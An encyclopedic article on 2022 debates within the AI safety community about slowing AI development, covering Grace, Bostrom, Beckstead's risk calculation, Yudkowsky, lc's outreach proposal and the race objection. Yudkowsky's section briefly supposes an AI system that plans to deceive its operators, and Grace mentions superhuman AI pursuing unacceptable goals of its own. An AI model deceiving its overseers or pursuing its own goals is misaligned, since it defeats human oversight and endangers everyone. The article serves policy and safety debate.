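# Proposals from within the AI safety community to slow AI development, 2022

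## What slowing AI meant, and why it was rarely discussed before 2022

In 2022 some people who expected advanced AI to end in catastrophe, perhaps in human extinction, began to argue publicly that researchers, companies and governments should slow its development. Most of them came from the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and writers whose main concern is such a catastrophe. Many in that community take part in LessWrong, a discussion site, and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Two of the community's older institutions were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. The community worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds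 people across most intellectual work, would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

The organisations that build the most capable AI systems are called labs. In 2022 the best known were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, for instance through a better training method or a larger model. Alignment research aims to make a system pursue what its makers intend. The boundary between the two is blurry, and some people went into capabilities research because they thought it was the best preparation for alignment work.

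According to Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI safety community's plan for about fifteen years was to solve alignment before anyone built AGI. People could improve the chances of finishing in time by doing alignment research faster or by delaying AGI, and nearly all the effort went into faster research. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thought this was a mistake, and her essay became the best-known case for considering a delay.

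### Three meanings of slowing

Grace used the phrase broadly. It could mean slowing AI progress in general, as a decline in overall AI funding would. It could mean moving effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger, as might happen if widespread worry about very large models sent people and money to other projects. Or it could mean halting some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. For the halt, she imagined AI researchers agreeing that certain systems pose catastrophic risks and not building them until that changes, which might never happen if a system is intrinsically unsafe.

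The effects of slowing AI depend on how it is done. A general fall in funding delays medical applications along with dangerous ones, while shifting effort from one kind of AI research to another could leave the total amount unchanged. If a halt lasts until a safety condition is met, its length depends on how hard safety turns out to be.

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought Grace had counted too many different things as "slowing AI". In a comment on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a forum post linking to the essay, he said that cutting investment in computing power, moving people into safety work, holding back releases and agreeing on best practices were very different things, and that many of them were already happening. He would have reserved the phrase for reducing the rate at which peak or average AI capabilities improve worldwide, whether or not anyone deploys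 the systems.

Under Brundage's definition, a lab that finishes a model and then declines to release it has not slowed AI. Another commenter questioned this, arguing that fewer releases should mean less funding and therefore slower progress. Brundage replied that the link had historically been weak. Computing had become cheaper mainly for other reasons, such as general progress in semiconductors and demand from video games, and Google reportedly treated DeepMind as a long-term investment that did not need to make money right away. He acknowledged that this could change. He agreed with Grace that there had been relatively little work on slowing AI, even in his narrower sense.

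The view that people who fear AI should at least not speed it up was already popular. An engineer can act on that view alone by turning down a capabilities job, and a donor can do so by declining to fund a new lab. Actively slowing AI means changing what other people do, through persuasion, payment, public criticism or law. In Grace's experience, hardly anyone was considering how to slow AI now, or was willing to call it that. She acknowledged that some people were planning for labs to slow down together later, for example at deployment, and she knew of work on shifting effort between technologies, known as "differential progress".

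### Bostrom on the order of inventions

The idea behind "differential progress" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which set out the principle of differential technological development. The principle is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that could cause extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and speed up those that protect against such disasters. In biotechnology, for example, that means developing vaccines and sensors first and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

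One objection to slowing AI is that it cannot work. If a technology is feasible, someone will develop it, and a government that cuts funding only ensures that this happens in another country. Bostrom discussed this objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), and a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Differential technological development*, reproduces the relevant passages. He called the strong claim behind the objection the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give it.

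Bostrom thought policy could still matter if the conjecture is true. Even when a technology is certain to come, its effects depend on when it comes, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funding decisions influence all of these. He also noticed that researchers almost never argue that funding makes no difference when their own budgets are being increased, though by that logic the extra money would be wasted, since colleagues abroad would do the work anyway.

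He also offered a less cynical explanation of the double standard. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit B to the country that develops it and a larger harm H to everyone. A policymaker who believes H will happen regardless has a reason to develop the technology and collect B. This reasoning is sound only if the belief is true, and if every country holds it, they will together cause the harm each thought was inevitable.

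In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) argued that even if every harmful technology is eventually developed, it could help to "buy a little time". Protective technologies might arrive first, or at least the dangerous gap before they arrive might be shorter, and society might become better at handling dangerous inventions. But he noted that getting the order right does not solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage permanently. How much this limit matters for AI depends on how hard alignment is, which the AI safety community has never agreed on.

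The ideas needed to argue for slowing AI were in print well before 2022. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's arguments produced at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists slower development of machine superintelligence as a policy for decision-makers to consider. But applying the principle to AI requires deciding whether AI is a technology to slow or one to promote. In 2002 Bostrom had put superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce other dangers. For example, a superintelligence would speed up work on defences against dangerous nanomachines and so shorten the period without those defences, whereas nanotechnology would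 do little to make a later superintelligence safer.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason for not caring much about overall speed, which the *Differential technological development* summary also quotes. He argued that if the world of 1900 had appeared in 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. On this view, the general pace of technology has few lasting consequences compared with the order in which technologies arrive. That counts against hurrying, but it also makes a uniform slowdown look like a poor use of effort.

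### Beckstead's calculation

GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) quantified the idea that faster AI might make the world safer, as part of an inquiry into which sciences a philanthropist should want to accelerate. Nick Beckstead wrote it after moving from the Future of Humanity Institute to GiveWell, which researches where charitable money does the most good. He started with a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave humanity a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI.

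That leaves 14 points for all other risks. Beckstead spread them evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safely developed AI would make these risks negligible for the remaining years. Each year sooner that AI arrives then saves 0.16 points of other risk, which must be weighed against any risk that hurrying adds from AI itself. A one-year speed-up breaks even if it raises AI risk by about 3.3% of its original value, from 5% to roughly 5.16%. The break-even increase is about 16% for five years and about 33% for ten.

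If r is the ratio of AI risk to all other risk, bringing AI forward by X years leaves total risk unchanged when it raises AI risk by the fraction X / (85r).

The formula doesn't estimate how much a speed-up would raise AI risk, and Beckstead said he knew of no simple and reasonable way to model that. In his illustration, twenty more years of safety research would cut AI risk in half, from 5% to 2.5%, so each lost year of research would add an average of 0.125 points. That is less than the 0.16 points that faster AI would remove, so in the average year faster AI would reduce total risk. The margin is thin, though, and faster AI would increase total risk if the same twenty years of research removed a little over two-thirds of AI risk.

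Beckstead listed many weaknesses in his own argument. The other risks are unlikely to be spread evenly across the century. If advanced AI is due in 2050 and some dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, speeding up AI would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology. AI also might not remove other dangers, such as nuclear weapons. The survey's 5% figure presumably already reflected guesses about when AI would arrive and how well people would have prepared. He had little confidence in the survey figures and concluded that the net effect of faster AI was unclear. He did not recommend hurrying, but his argument cast doubt on the idea that anyone afraid of extinction must want AI to come later.

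Most of the disagreement is about the ratio r. Based on the survey figures, it is about 0.36. Brian Tomasik, a writer on the reduction of suffering, commented under the post that his own estimate was close to 10, and at that ratio a one-year speed-up is no longer worthwhile once it raises AI risk by just 0.12%. Beckstead's own model therefore supports an argument against speed for anyone who regards AI as by far the largest danger. This may be why the argument for speed faded. Grace mentioned it in 2022 as one she had not heard recently.

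Tomasik also had a reason that does not depend on r. Advanced AI would probably spread into space, and other causes of extinction would not, so people whose priority is preventing suffering might oppose faster AI even if it made extinction less likely. A few months later, Tomasik (2015), in *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*, argued that fast development could produce extremely powerful tools before society had worked out how to use them well. He wanted to ease the arms race in AI so that developers would take fewer risks and have more time to plan. He suggested doing this indirectly, through MIRI's research, more philosophical sophistication and better institutions for cooperation, and did not propose a campaign to slow the labs.

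### Whether the subject was taboo

In April 2022 the LessWrong user "lc" proposed trying to get leading AGI researchers to stop, and complained that people in the community treated such ideas as "quasi-taboo". As far as lc knew, nobody had posted about the subject on the site before.

The replies were split. One participant flatly denied that there was a taboo, having discussed the question on and off with people for five years, and argued that an idea was not forbidden just because others disagreed with it or took it less seriously than they should. Another had always found the idea obvious and was surprised that it got so little discussion, but felt no inhibition about it. Others recognised what lc described, including one who reported a wordless reluctance even to think about the subject, like the embarrassment of asking a stranger an inane question. Participants also pointed out that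 dozens of people at AI governance research groups were already doing outreach, mostly to governments and partly to labs. lc then conceded that "taboo" had been the wrong word for what had felt like a lot of odd resistance.

The participant with the five years of conversations had argued against slowing AI for most of that time, for strategic reasons. Governments find it very hard to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists are nearly unanimous. The participant thought limiting AI would be harder still because the acknowledged experts worked in the industry, as if petroleum engineers were the only authorities on the climate. They wanted to win over people in the industry first, and thought calls for a ban would antagonise them. By 2022 the participant had come to support slowing AI, partly because their median forecast for AGI had moved from around 2040 to around 2030, which left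 less time for persuasion.

Eight months later Grace agreed with lc that there seemed to have been a quasi-taboo. She thought it probably explained much of the missing discussion, but that the taboo itself needed explaining. She suspected that people associated slowing AI with uncooperative or antisocial behaviour. She also cautioned that she saw only part of a large community, and that things might look different in Washington or elsewhere in Berkeley.

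These accounts are recollections, and nobody counted posts or surveyed anyone. But they conflict less than the word "taboo" suggests. lc was complaining about the absence of public argument and organised effort, while those who objected were mostly remembering private conversations in which people raised the idea of slowing AI and rejected it. If people reject an idea in private for years on strategic grounds, a newcomer who finds nothing written down can think it is forbidden. Grace, Brundage and several of those who rejected the word "taboo" all remarked on how little public discussion there was.

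### Chronology

Most of the 2022 texts on slowing AI appeared before 30 November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to a mass public. Besides Yudkowsky, lc and Grace, writers on the subject that year included Nate Soares, who then headed MIRI; the blogger Scott Alexander; and Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen, who proposed that more people work on "buying time". In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publicly called for a pause, demanding that developers stop training more powerful systems for a stated time.

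| Date | Author or organisation | Text or event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* |
| April 2022 | lc | Post on LessWrong about stopping AGI research |
| June 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | *AGI Ruin* |
| 15 July 2022 | Nate Soares | *A note about differential technological development* |
| August 2022 | Scott Alexander | *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* |
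| November 2022 | Wasil, Jimenez and Larsen | Proposal on "buying time" |
| **30 November 2022** | **OpenAI** | **Release of ChatGPT** |
| 22 December 2022 | Grace | *Let's think about slowing down AI* |
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* |
| 29 March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Article in *Time* |

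## April to July 2022: pessimism about alignment and the first call to stop AGI research

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He wrote that it was by then obvious that people were not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Because he posted on April Fools' Day, some readers were unsure whether he was serious. A commenter replied that only the title and the last answer in the post were jokes, an explanation the commenter had checked with Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's pessimism predated the post. In December 2020, Soares had reported that a research push the institute started in 2017 had largely failed.

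People who shared this pessimism disagreed about the value of delay. More time looks valuable if alignment research is failing, and lc argued that same month that the most pessimistic people should be working hardest to slow AGI down. Yudkowsky thought that if the careful labs stopped, others would reach the same point a year or two later, and humanity's chances would still be close to zero.

### Yudkowsky on the limits of restraint

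Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising p from 50% to about 67% adds one bit, and so does raising it from 0.01% to 0.02%. He wanted a measure that gave people credit for improving a very bad situation, because it is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival leaves it near 0%.

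Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would die with more dignity if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger well enough to back off. But he expected that if they did, Facebook AI Research, Meta's AI laboratory, would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He did not think the main problem was getting people to listen.

He also doubted that labs would stop at all. In the scenario he described, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks find signs that a system may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do, but nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't do this. The evidence is ambiguous and rival projects are close behind, so the managers carry on. In his argument, rivals both limit what a lab gains by stopping and give its managers an excuse not to stop.

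A fuller version followed on 5 June in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky (2022) listed his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. His fourth point was that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them, so weaker and weaker organisations become able to build it over time. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

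Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to build a lethal system, five others would be able to as well. If some developers held back, the delay would last only until one that did not hold back could build the system. Even if the leader and four of the five followers refrained, the fifth would end the delay within two years. He allowed one exception, a complete halt to progress in both computer hardware and software across the whole Earth.

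Yudkowsky believed that developers not only faced a deadline but also had to get alignment right on their first attempt with a dangerously capable system, since a failure would leave nobody to try again. He thought either condition alone would make alignment extremely hard by historical standards. Delay would ease the deadline without allowing a second attempt. He did not think alignment was impossible in principle, and he expected that researchers could solve it through ordinary science if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

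Instead of restraint, he wanted a "pivotal act", a large action by an aligned AGI that would stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example was burning all the GPUs in the world, which he said he didn't advocate but used to indicate roughly how powerful the system would have to be. He argued that no weak and obviously safe AI could do anything comparable, because if the task were that easy, people could already do it themselves. A pivotal act therefore required aligning a system powerful enough to stop everyone else. He thought alignment was going terribly and that nobody knew how to make such a system safe.

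Yudkowsky stated the gaps between developers as judgements and did not derive them. He suggested a year in April, and anywhere from six months to three years in June. More importantly, the gaps depend partly on what the leaders do. He named published algorithms as one reason that other developers catch up. If a leading lab stopped its research and publishing, the developers relying on its results would take longer. The calculation above treats their dates as fixed, so it probably understates the delay in that case.

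Grace questioned whether a year or two was the right scale. It seemed to her that regulation or public distaste often slows a technology by much more. She also thought Yudkowsky was assuming a world full of organisations that either wanted to destroy it or were badly mistaken about the danger, which she did not consider certain.

She thought even a short delay could be worth a lot. Safety research would continue, and each extra year would add eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny fraction would have to go towards the problem. International relations might improve. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did at the start of the pandemic in early 2020, and people who changed their minds during one year of delay might grant another. If she was right, adding up the gaps between today's developers leaves out much of the benefit, because an early delay could make later ones easier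 to obtain. But this depends on the public and governments changing their minds, and in 2022 neither she nor Yudkowsky could show whether that would happen.

MIRI eventually pursued the exception that Yudkowsky had allowed. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Yudkowsky's despair about alignment in 2022 had come with doubts about restraint, but by 2024 MIRI's assessment of politics had changed and it was campaigning for a halt.

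### How readers took the pessimism

Readers reacted very differently to the April post. A computer science student at MIT wrote that it had convinced two out of three friends, including the student, not to work on AI or alignment. Another reader concluded that nobody knew what to do and that leaving the problem to experts was a mistake, and decided to try to solve alignment. These reports come from a few people who chose to comment, so they don't show which reaction was more common.

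One participant told the student that many people in the field disagreed with Yudkowsky's basic perspective and thought him wildly overconfident. The participant agreed with him, though, that anyone persuaded by the arguments for doom should work on improving the odds instead of assuming that the problem isn't real. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, makes a similar point about motivation. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still save a losing hand. The reply's author was willing to assume that humanity was very likely doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, but found "dying with dignity" depressing and doubted that it would help anyone maximise those odds.

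Some readers wanted to raise the alarm more loudly. One suggested persuading Elon Musk of how bad the situation was. Another participant replied that the community had already helped persuade Musk in 2014. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute the next year, but he also helped create OpenAI, which many people in the community considered one of the most damaging things anyone had done. The participant who replied believed that the community had, on net, brought AGI closer, because a substantial number of people had gone into capabilities research after finding the risk arguments compelling.

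Another participant said the community's argument had two parts, that AI will be very powerful and that this could be very dangerous. The community had worried that politicians would hear only the first part, so it told clever technical people instead. As far as the participant could tell, the technical people also heard only the first part. These are insiders' judgements, and nobody measured the effect on AI timelines, but they help explain why people desperate for more time might distrust a public campaign to get it.

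Despair about alignment also led people to discuss extreme measures. Yudkowsky warned against unethical schemes justified by the claim that everyone would otherwise die. He thought such schemes usually did harm, and saw no sense in giving up one's ethics for a plan that would fail anyway. In one LessWrong exchange, someone defended last-ditch ways to gain time. Another person asked how likely the world was to survive even with three or six more years, and the first admitted that the odds were low. The second summed up the plan as doing "the bad thing" before almost certainly dying anyway, and advised stepping back and not damaging the reputations of people who were still gathering resources and watching for an opportunity.

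The objection is that an illegal or violent attempt to gain a few years could discredit the people best placed to use that time. It does not imply that delay has no value or rule out lawful persuasion, which was what lc had in mind.

### lc's proposal

lc began with Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. Israel has missile defences, but it is a small country and does not rely on them alone. It also tries to delay the programme by getting its allies to impose sanctions, sabotaging facilities and encouraging nuclear researchers to defect. In lc's comparison, alignment research plays the part of missile defence. It might protect people once the dangerous technology exists, but those who doubt that it will work should also try to stop the technology from arriving.

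According to lc, telling Israeli strategists that Iran will get the bomb eventually would not persuade them to give up. Iran might never succeed, or might succeed only after everyone now living in Israel has died. Even if Iran were going to succeed tomorrow, a one-day delay would still benefit everyone who got to live through the extra day. By the same argument, delaying AGI by a day would benefit billions of people.

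Many LessWrong users thought AGI would be much worse than a nuclear-armed Iran, and some also saw little or no hope in existing safety work. lc found it strange that these people spent so little effort on getting leading researchers to stop. lc saw no good reason to think nuclear weapons were harder to develop than AGI or needed more genius. If depriving a programme of scientists could help delay the bomb, it might delay AGI too.

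lc thought some researchers had confused alignment theory with the goal it was supposed to serve. The goal was to prevent or delay a catastrophe, and a complete mathematical account of agents was only one possible way to do that. lc did not ask people to abandon alignment research, and later said that others, lc included, could try delaying tactics while alignment researchers carried on.

lc had already tried something of the kind with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that released large language models like the ones OpenAI kept to itself. lc joined its online chat, found that many members already agreed that AGI was dangerous, and told them that their work was making things worse. They answered with a standard written defence. lc then argued with Leo Gao and a few others for about an hour. Some eventually agreed that publishing a particular technical post had been a bad idea, and some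 admitted to what may have been an unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work regardless of the danger.

Soon afterwards EleutherAI took several steps, including trying to use its models for alignment research. lc had a sense that the conversation had helped but admitted to not knowing whether it had. There is little reason to think it did, since the group's written defence had already alluded to those steps. lc also wasn't sure that EleutherAI's research had sped up AGI. At most, the episode showed that a researcher in a group that already accepted the premise could hear this criticism without ending the conversation.

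lc wanted an organisation to do this properly. It could work out which research was speeding up AI development, compare ways of approaching researchers, talk to the same ones more than once, and help those who wanted to leave find other careers. lc felt unable to start such an organisation and begged readers to do it.

This plan avoided part of the problem with alerting Musk. Telling outsiders that AI will be powerful might attract them to it, but researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI were already building it, so lc saw little danger of accidentally recruiting more people. One participant disagreed, arguing that what people pursue within AI research matters more than whether they call it AGI. Someone already working on AI could still move to a more dangerous line of research after hearing which one critics feared most.

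The comparison with Israel was also weak because Israel has the resources of a state, while lc was proposing a volunteer effort. One critic added that AGI research was a national interest, so the volunteers would face an opponent much stronger than Iran. lc saw no sign that Congress or the State Department had more than a symbolic commitment to AGI. Most of the research was private, and lc thought it employed the sort of people who tend to worry about extinction.

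Another participant noted that Israel had allegedly killed Iranian scientists and urged readers not to harm AI researchers. lc had called for outreach and nonviolent resistance, and the trial with EleutherAI involved only conversation. By the time of a later review, the post had nearly 650 points from LessWrong users, and one commenter took the apparent majority agreement as a sign that the supposed consensus against such ideas might not be real.

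### Replacements, and who would leave

According to one commenter, AI development has no bottleneck like Iran's limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges. Countless researchers could switch from neighbouring fields, and countless labs would hire people from DeepMind and OpenAI if those two closed. Another participant listed Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent, Sberbank and the US National Security Agency, along with thousands of startups. Because AI required less and less computing power and knowledge, this participant thought that preventing it would require changing the direction of technological culture worldwide, whereas solving alignment would settle the matter.

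lc replied that none of these resources was unlimited, least of all talent. Very few people could do and publish high-level work of this kind, and lc claimed that second-tier labs were already ten times less effective than DeepMind for that reason. Perhaps other physicists could have replaced Oppenheimer or von Neumann without delaying the atomic bomb, but lc doubted it. The aim was also to get people out of AGI research altogether, or to change what their organisations did. A researcher who simply moved from DeepMind to a competitor would not count as a success.

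lc also disagreed with critics about why companies paid for this research. Shareholders gain little when a lab gives its findings away in a paper, so lc attributed much of the funding to the enthusiasm of senior people, which might fade if respected scientists resigned on ethical grounds. But some of the work was clearly profitable. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind had used AI to cut the cooling bill at Google's data centres by 40%. If useful products keep appearing on the way to AGI, a company has a reason to hire replacements even if its executives lose interest in AGI itself.

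lc conceded that the plan had limits. It would fail if computing power became the only constraint, or if it became common knowledge that anyone with roughly $1 billion to $10 billion could build AGI. At that point there would be nothing left for DeepMind to publish that could speed others up. This concession identifies much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky. He expected progress in chips and algorithms to carry weaker developers over the line within a couple of years, while lc thought a few labs still supplied insights that the others needed. The 2022 discussion included no measurement of how far followers depended on the leaders, so it could not settle the point.

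A second objection is that even if the campaign worked on some people, those most worried about alignment would be the easiest to persuade, and their departure would leave AGI to people who cared less. If careful researchers left DeepMind, for example, a less careful team at Meta might build AGI first.

In a hypothetical field of 100 equally productive researchers, 20 of whom worry about safety, the departure of ten worried researchers would shrink the workforce by 10% but also lower the worried share from 20% to about 11%. This may be worthwhile if what matters is when AGI arrives, but it may be harmful if the worried employees would have stopped a dangerous project at the last moment. The campaign's value therefore depends on what concerned researchers would do if they stayed.

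lc did not want to remove anyone who was genuinely working on alignment. As for the others, lc thought their good intentions counted for little if their actual work brought AGI closer, and compared the objection to keeping Iranian scientists in place because they might restrain more radical colleagues. lc also thought some researchers would accept the argument but keep their jobs out of inertia. They could still push their lab towards alignment research and help build safeguards from inside.

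Grace also doubted that having concerned people in the room would help much. She argued that if superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue unacceptable goals of their own, people's feelings about switching them on matter very little if they do it anyway. She still said she would pay a lot to be in the room to try. Her argument is stronger against an employee who worries but carries on than against someone with the authority to cancel a project. lc's proposal did not say how to tell the two apart.

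### The risk of alienating AI researchers

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes made the most discussed objection. He imagined a safety advocate accusing a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse and demanding help in opposing progress. The researcher would tell the advocate to go away. Worse, the researcher would remember the encounter and dismiss the next person to raise the subject, even one with a better argument. Byrnes wanted advocates to treat AI researchers as future allies and win them over gently, starting from what the researchers already believed.

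He granted that one could be more direct with people who already accepted that AGI was likely to end in disaster, and suggested that this was why lc's conversation at EleutherAI had gone well. lc agreed, and said that approaches to OpenAI would have to be different and approaches to DeepMind more different still, but wanted to experiment. Both wanted to persuade researchers through conversation, so they were closer on this point than the tone of the exchange suggests. They differed more over how soon to ask someone to stop.

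Others recalled campaigns that had gone wrong. One commenter had grown up around supporters of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The commenter wrote that dozens of passionate and brilliant advocates had made the idea seem even more fringe, then blamed the public for being stupid. Another mentioned game-theoretic models by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, which reportedly predicted that sanctions on Iran would destroy domestic opposition to nuclear weapons. If so, lc's own comparison suggests that outside pressure can weaken insiders who might have argued for restraint.

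One participant in the discussion offered another possible explanation for the lack of interest in campaigning, but wasn't sure it was correct. The participant said that AI governance researchers hoped to become the experts whom officials would consult in an emergency. Officials may agree to drastic measures during a crisis, as they did with the COVID lockdowns, but they might not trust people who had previously caused trouble through grassroots activism. If this explanation is correct, a small public campaign could use up influence that would be more useful later.

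Byrnes had a similar worry about regulation. In a passage Grace quotes, he predicts that attempts to slow AGI research by law would fail because politicians, businesses and voters like science and technology, which create jobs and cure diseases. He also predicts that such attempts would lead AI researchers to see alignment researchers as enemies or Luddites. Grace also cites Yudkowsky's worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs.

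Grace objected to the idea that pushing for slower progress amounts to "defecting" against AI researchers. In game theory, a player defects by gaining at the other players' expense. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world either, and many agree that the risk is serious, so calling for caution may be in their interests. She pointed to a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction.

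She also argued that researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She saw little sense in calling an arrangement cooperative if safety advocates kept quiet about what they wanted while capabilities researchers went on building dangerous systems. She thought advocates who feared retaliation should say "we might get punished" and stop accusing themselves of betrayal. The accusation could do harm, she thought, by teaching AI researchers to see ordinary disagreement as treachery. She compared this to describing every evening out with friends as cheating on a partner, who may then come to feel hurt by something innocent.

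This is a good answer to the moral charge, but much of Byrnes's objection was a prediction about how people would react. The survey doesn't rule out researchers responding angrily to a reasonable request, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still resent being told to stop, or believe their own lab is the safest place for the work. Grace accepted that people in charge of AI development might react badly.

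Her more practical answer was that the AI safety community did not have to do everything itself. Even if AI researchers would see a campaign by their friends in that community as a betrayal, many other people have a stake in the outcome and no friendships with AI researchers to lose. They could press for slower progress while safety researchers kept talking to the labs. This would work only if the labs distinguished between the two groups, which might be difficult if the campaigners had taken their arguments from the safety researchers.

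The participant who had opposed calls for a ban for years, for much the same reason as Byrnes, changed their mind partly because they now expected AGI sooner. They had also reconsidered their assumption that alarming demonstrations and minor disasters would alert people to the danger and make AGI easier to slow as it drew near. If that assumption was wrong, waiting for a better moment could mean waiting until it was too late.

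They still didn't want individuals to start campaigning on their own. They worried about the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people separately decide whether to take a risky step, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to go ahead, and everyone bears the consequences. They wanted a well-coordinated group to plan any effort carefully, probably in consultation with the rest of the community.

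## August 2022: the objection that slowing down means losing the race

The race objection is the claim that whoever slows down hands the lead to someone more reckless or with worse values. Yudkowsky had raised one form of it in April, when he warned that if the careful labs backed off, a less careful one would soon reach the same point. On 8 August 2022, Scott Alexander presented a broader form on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, where he applied it to countries as well as labs.

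Alexander began with the case for slowing down. In the version that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released the next day, he imagines oil companies and environmental campaigners belonging to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would do the capabilities work and Greenpeace would do the safety work. They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and go into coal. Alexander thought AI safety was like this. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies making AI more powerful. Yet many safety researchers believed that nobody knew how to align a superintelligent system and that the best hope was to delay one until somebody did.

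Alexander raised the possibility that AI safety advocates should behave more like environmentalists. He had in mind being a little colder towards a friend who takes a capabilities job, or campaigning for regulation. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which he thought would destroy their support at once. Even unwise regulation might help, since burdensome rules would also slow the industry. He cited the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as rules that had effectively stopped an industry.

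The comparison leaves out people who want the technology's promised benefits but would rather get them another way. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a later reply, calls for an AI equivalent of the environmentalists who work on alternative energy. Such people would pursue abundant energy or longer lives directly, and would reject the idea that someone must first build AGI and ask it for these things.

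### OpenAI in 2040 or China in 2048

Alexander said readers often asked him why the AI safety community didn't do more to oppose AI companies, which he thought was a great question. His main answer was competition from China. American regulations do not bind Chinese developers, and the Chinese government had described leadership in AI as a cornerstone of national security. A slowdown that began with American safety advocates would mostly slow America, and the outcome would then depend on the competence and values of whoever was ahead.

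The same reasoning applies to companies. Public criticism is likely to discourage the friendliest and most careful labs first, because they are the ones that listen. Alexander asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook to get it in 2044, or China to get it in 2048.

He chose the dates for illustration, but in his example removing OpenAI and Facebook from the field gains eight years, far more than the year or two Yudkowsky expected. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what alignment researchers could do with the time. The later date looks better if OpenAI would have had no idea how to align its system in 2040, because its good intentions would then help little. If OpenAI would have been close to a solution, the extra eight years matter less and who builds the system matters more.

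Alexander also thought safety advocates' friendship with the labs was useful because it helped people inside the companies take safety seriously. Advocates might lose that friendship by campaigning against the labs, much as Byrnes had feared in April.

An agreement with China would remove the problem, as earlier agreements had limited arms and pollution. Alexander thought this sounded really hard. But when he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. He therefore thought a deal was unlikely, but no less likely than solving alignment, which his own community had been relying on for years.

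Grace thought the objection also took too narrow a view of who could act. If the United States would pass laws against dangerous AI but for its fear of China pulling ahead, she argued, then China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down, and can expect the Americans to agree. She found it odd that people assumed they could influence only one country. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and the hundred or so who replied were much like the Americans she dealt with. The replies gave her some reason to think that people in other countries could be influenced, though getting a government to change its policy is much harder than getting researchers to answer an email.

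In a 2024 forum discussion, people in effective altruism disagreed about how common the race objection had been among them. One participant recalled "we need to beat China" as the mainstream position just before ChatGPT came out. Another did not remember it that way, and attributed this to spending more time with pessimists, who saw little point in competing to build something lethal. A third thought the hawkish view belonged mainly to people who had spent time in Washington, where it was damaging to seem relaxed about China.

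### Races against rivals who were not racing

The race objection assumes that the rival is racing. Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, had questioned this in *Are you really in a race?* (May 2022), three months before Alexander's essay. He described two American crash programmes against rivals that had no such programme.

The first was the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. In 1939 he and Einstein nevertheless urged President Roosevelt to start work on a bomb, because they believed Hitler might get one first. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, who led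 the research, also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere.

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US national income in its peak year, an expense that would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Belfield thought it plausible that the scientists had brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He speculated that international control would have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

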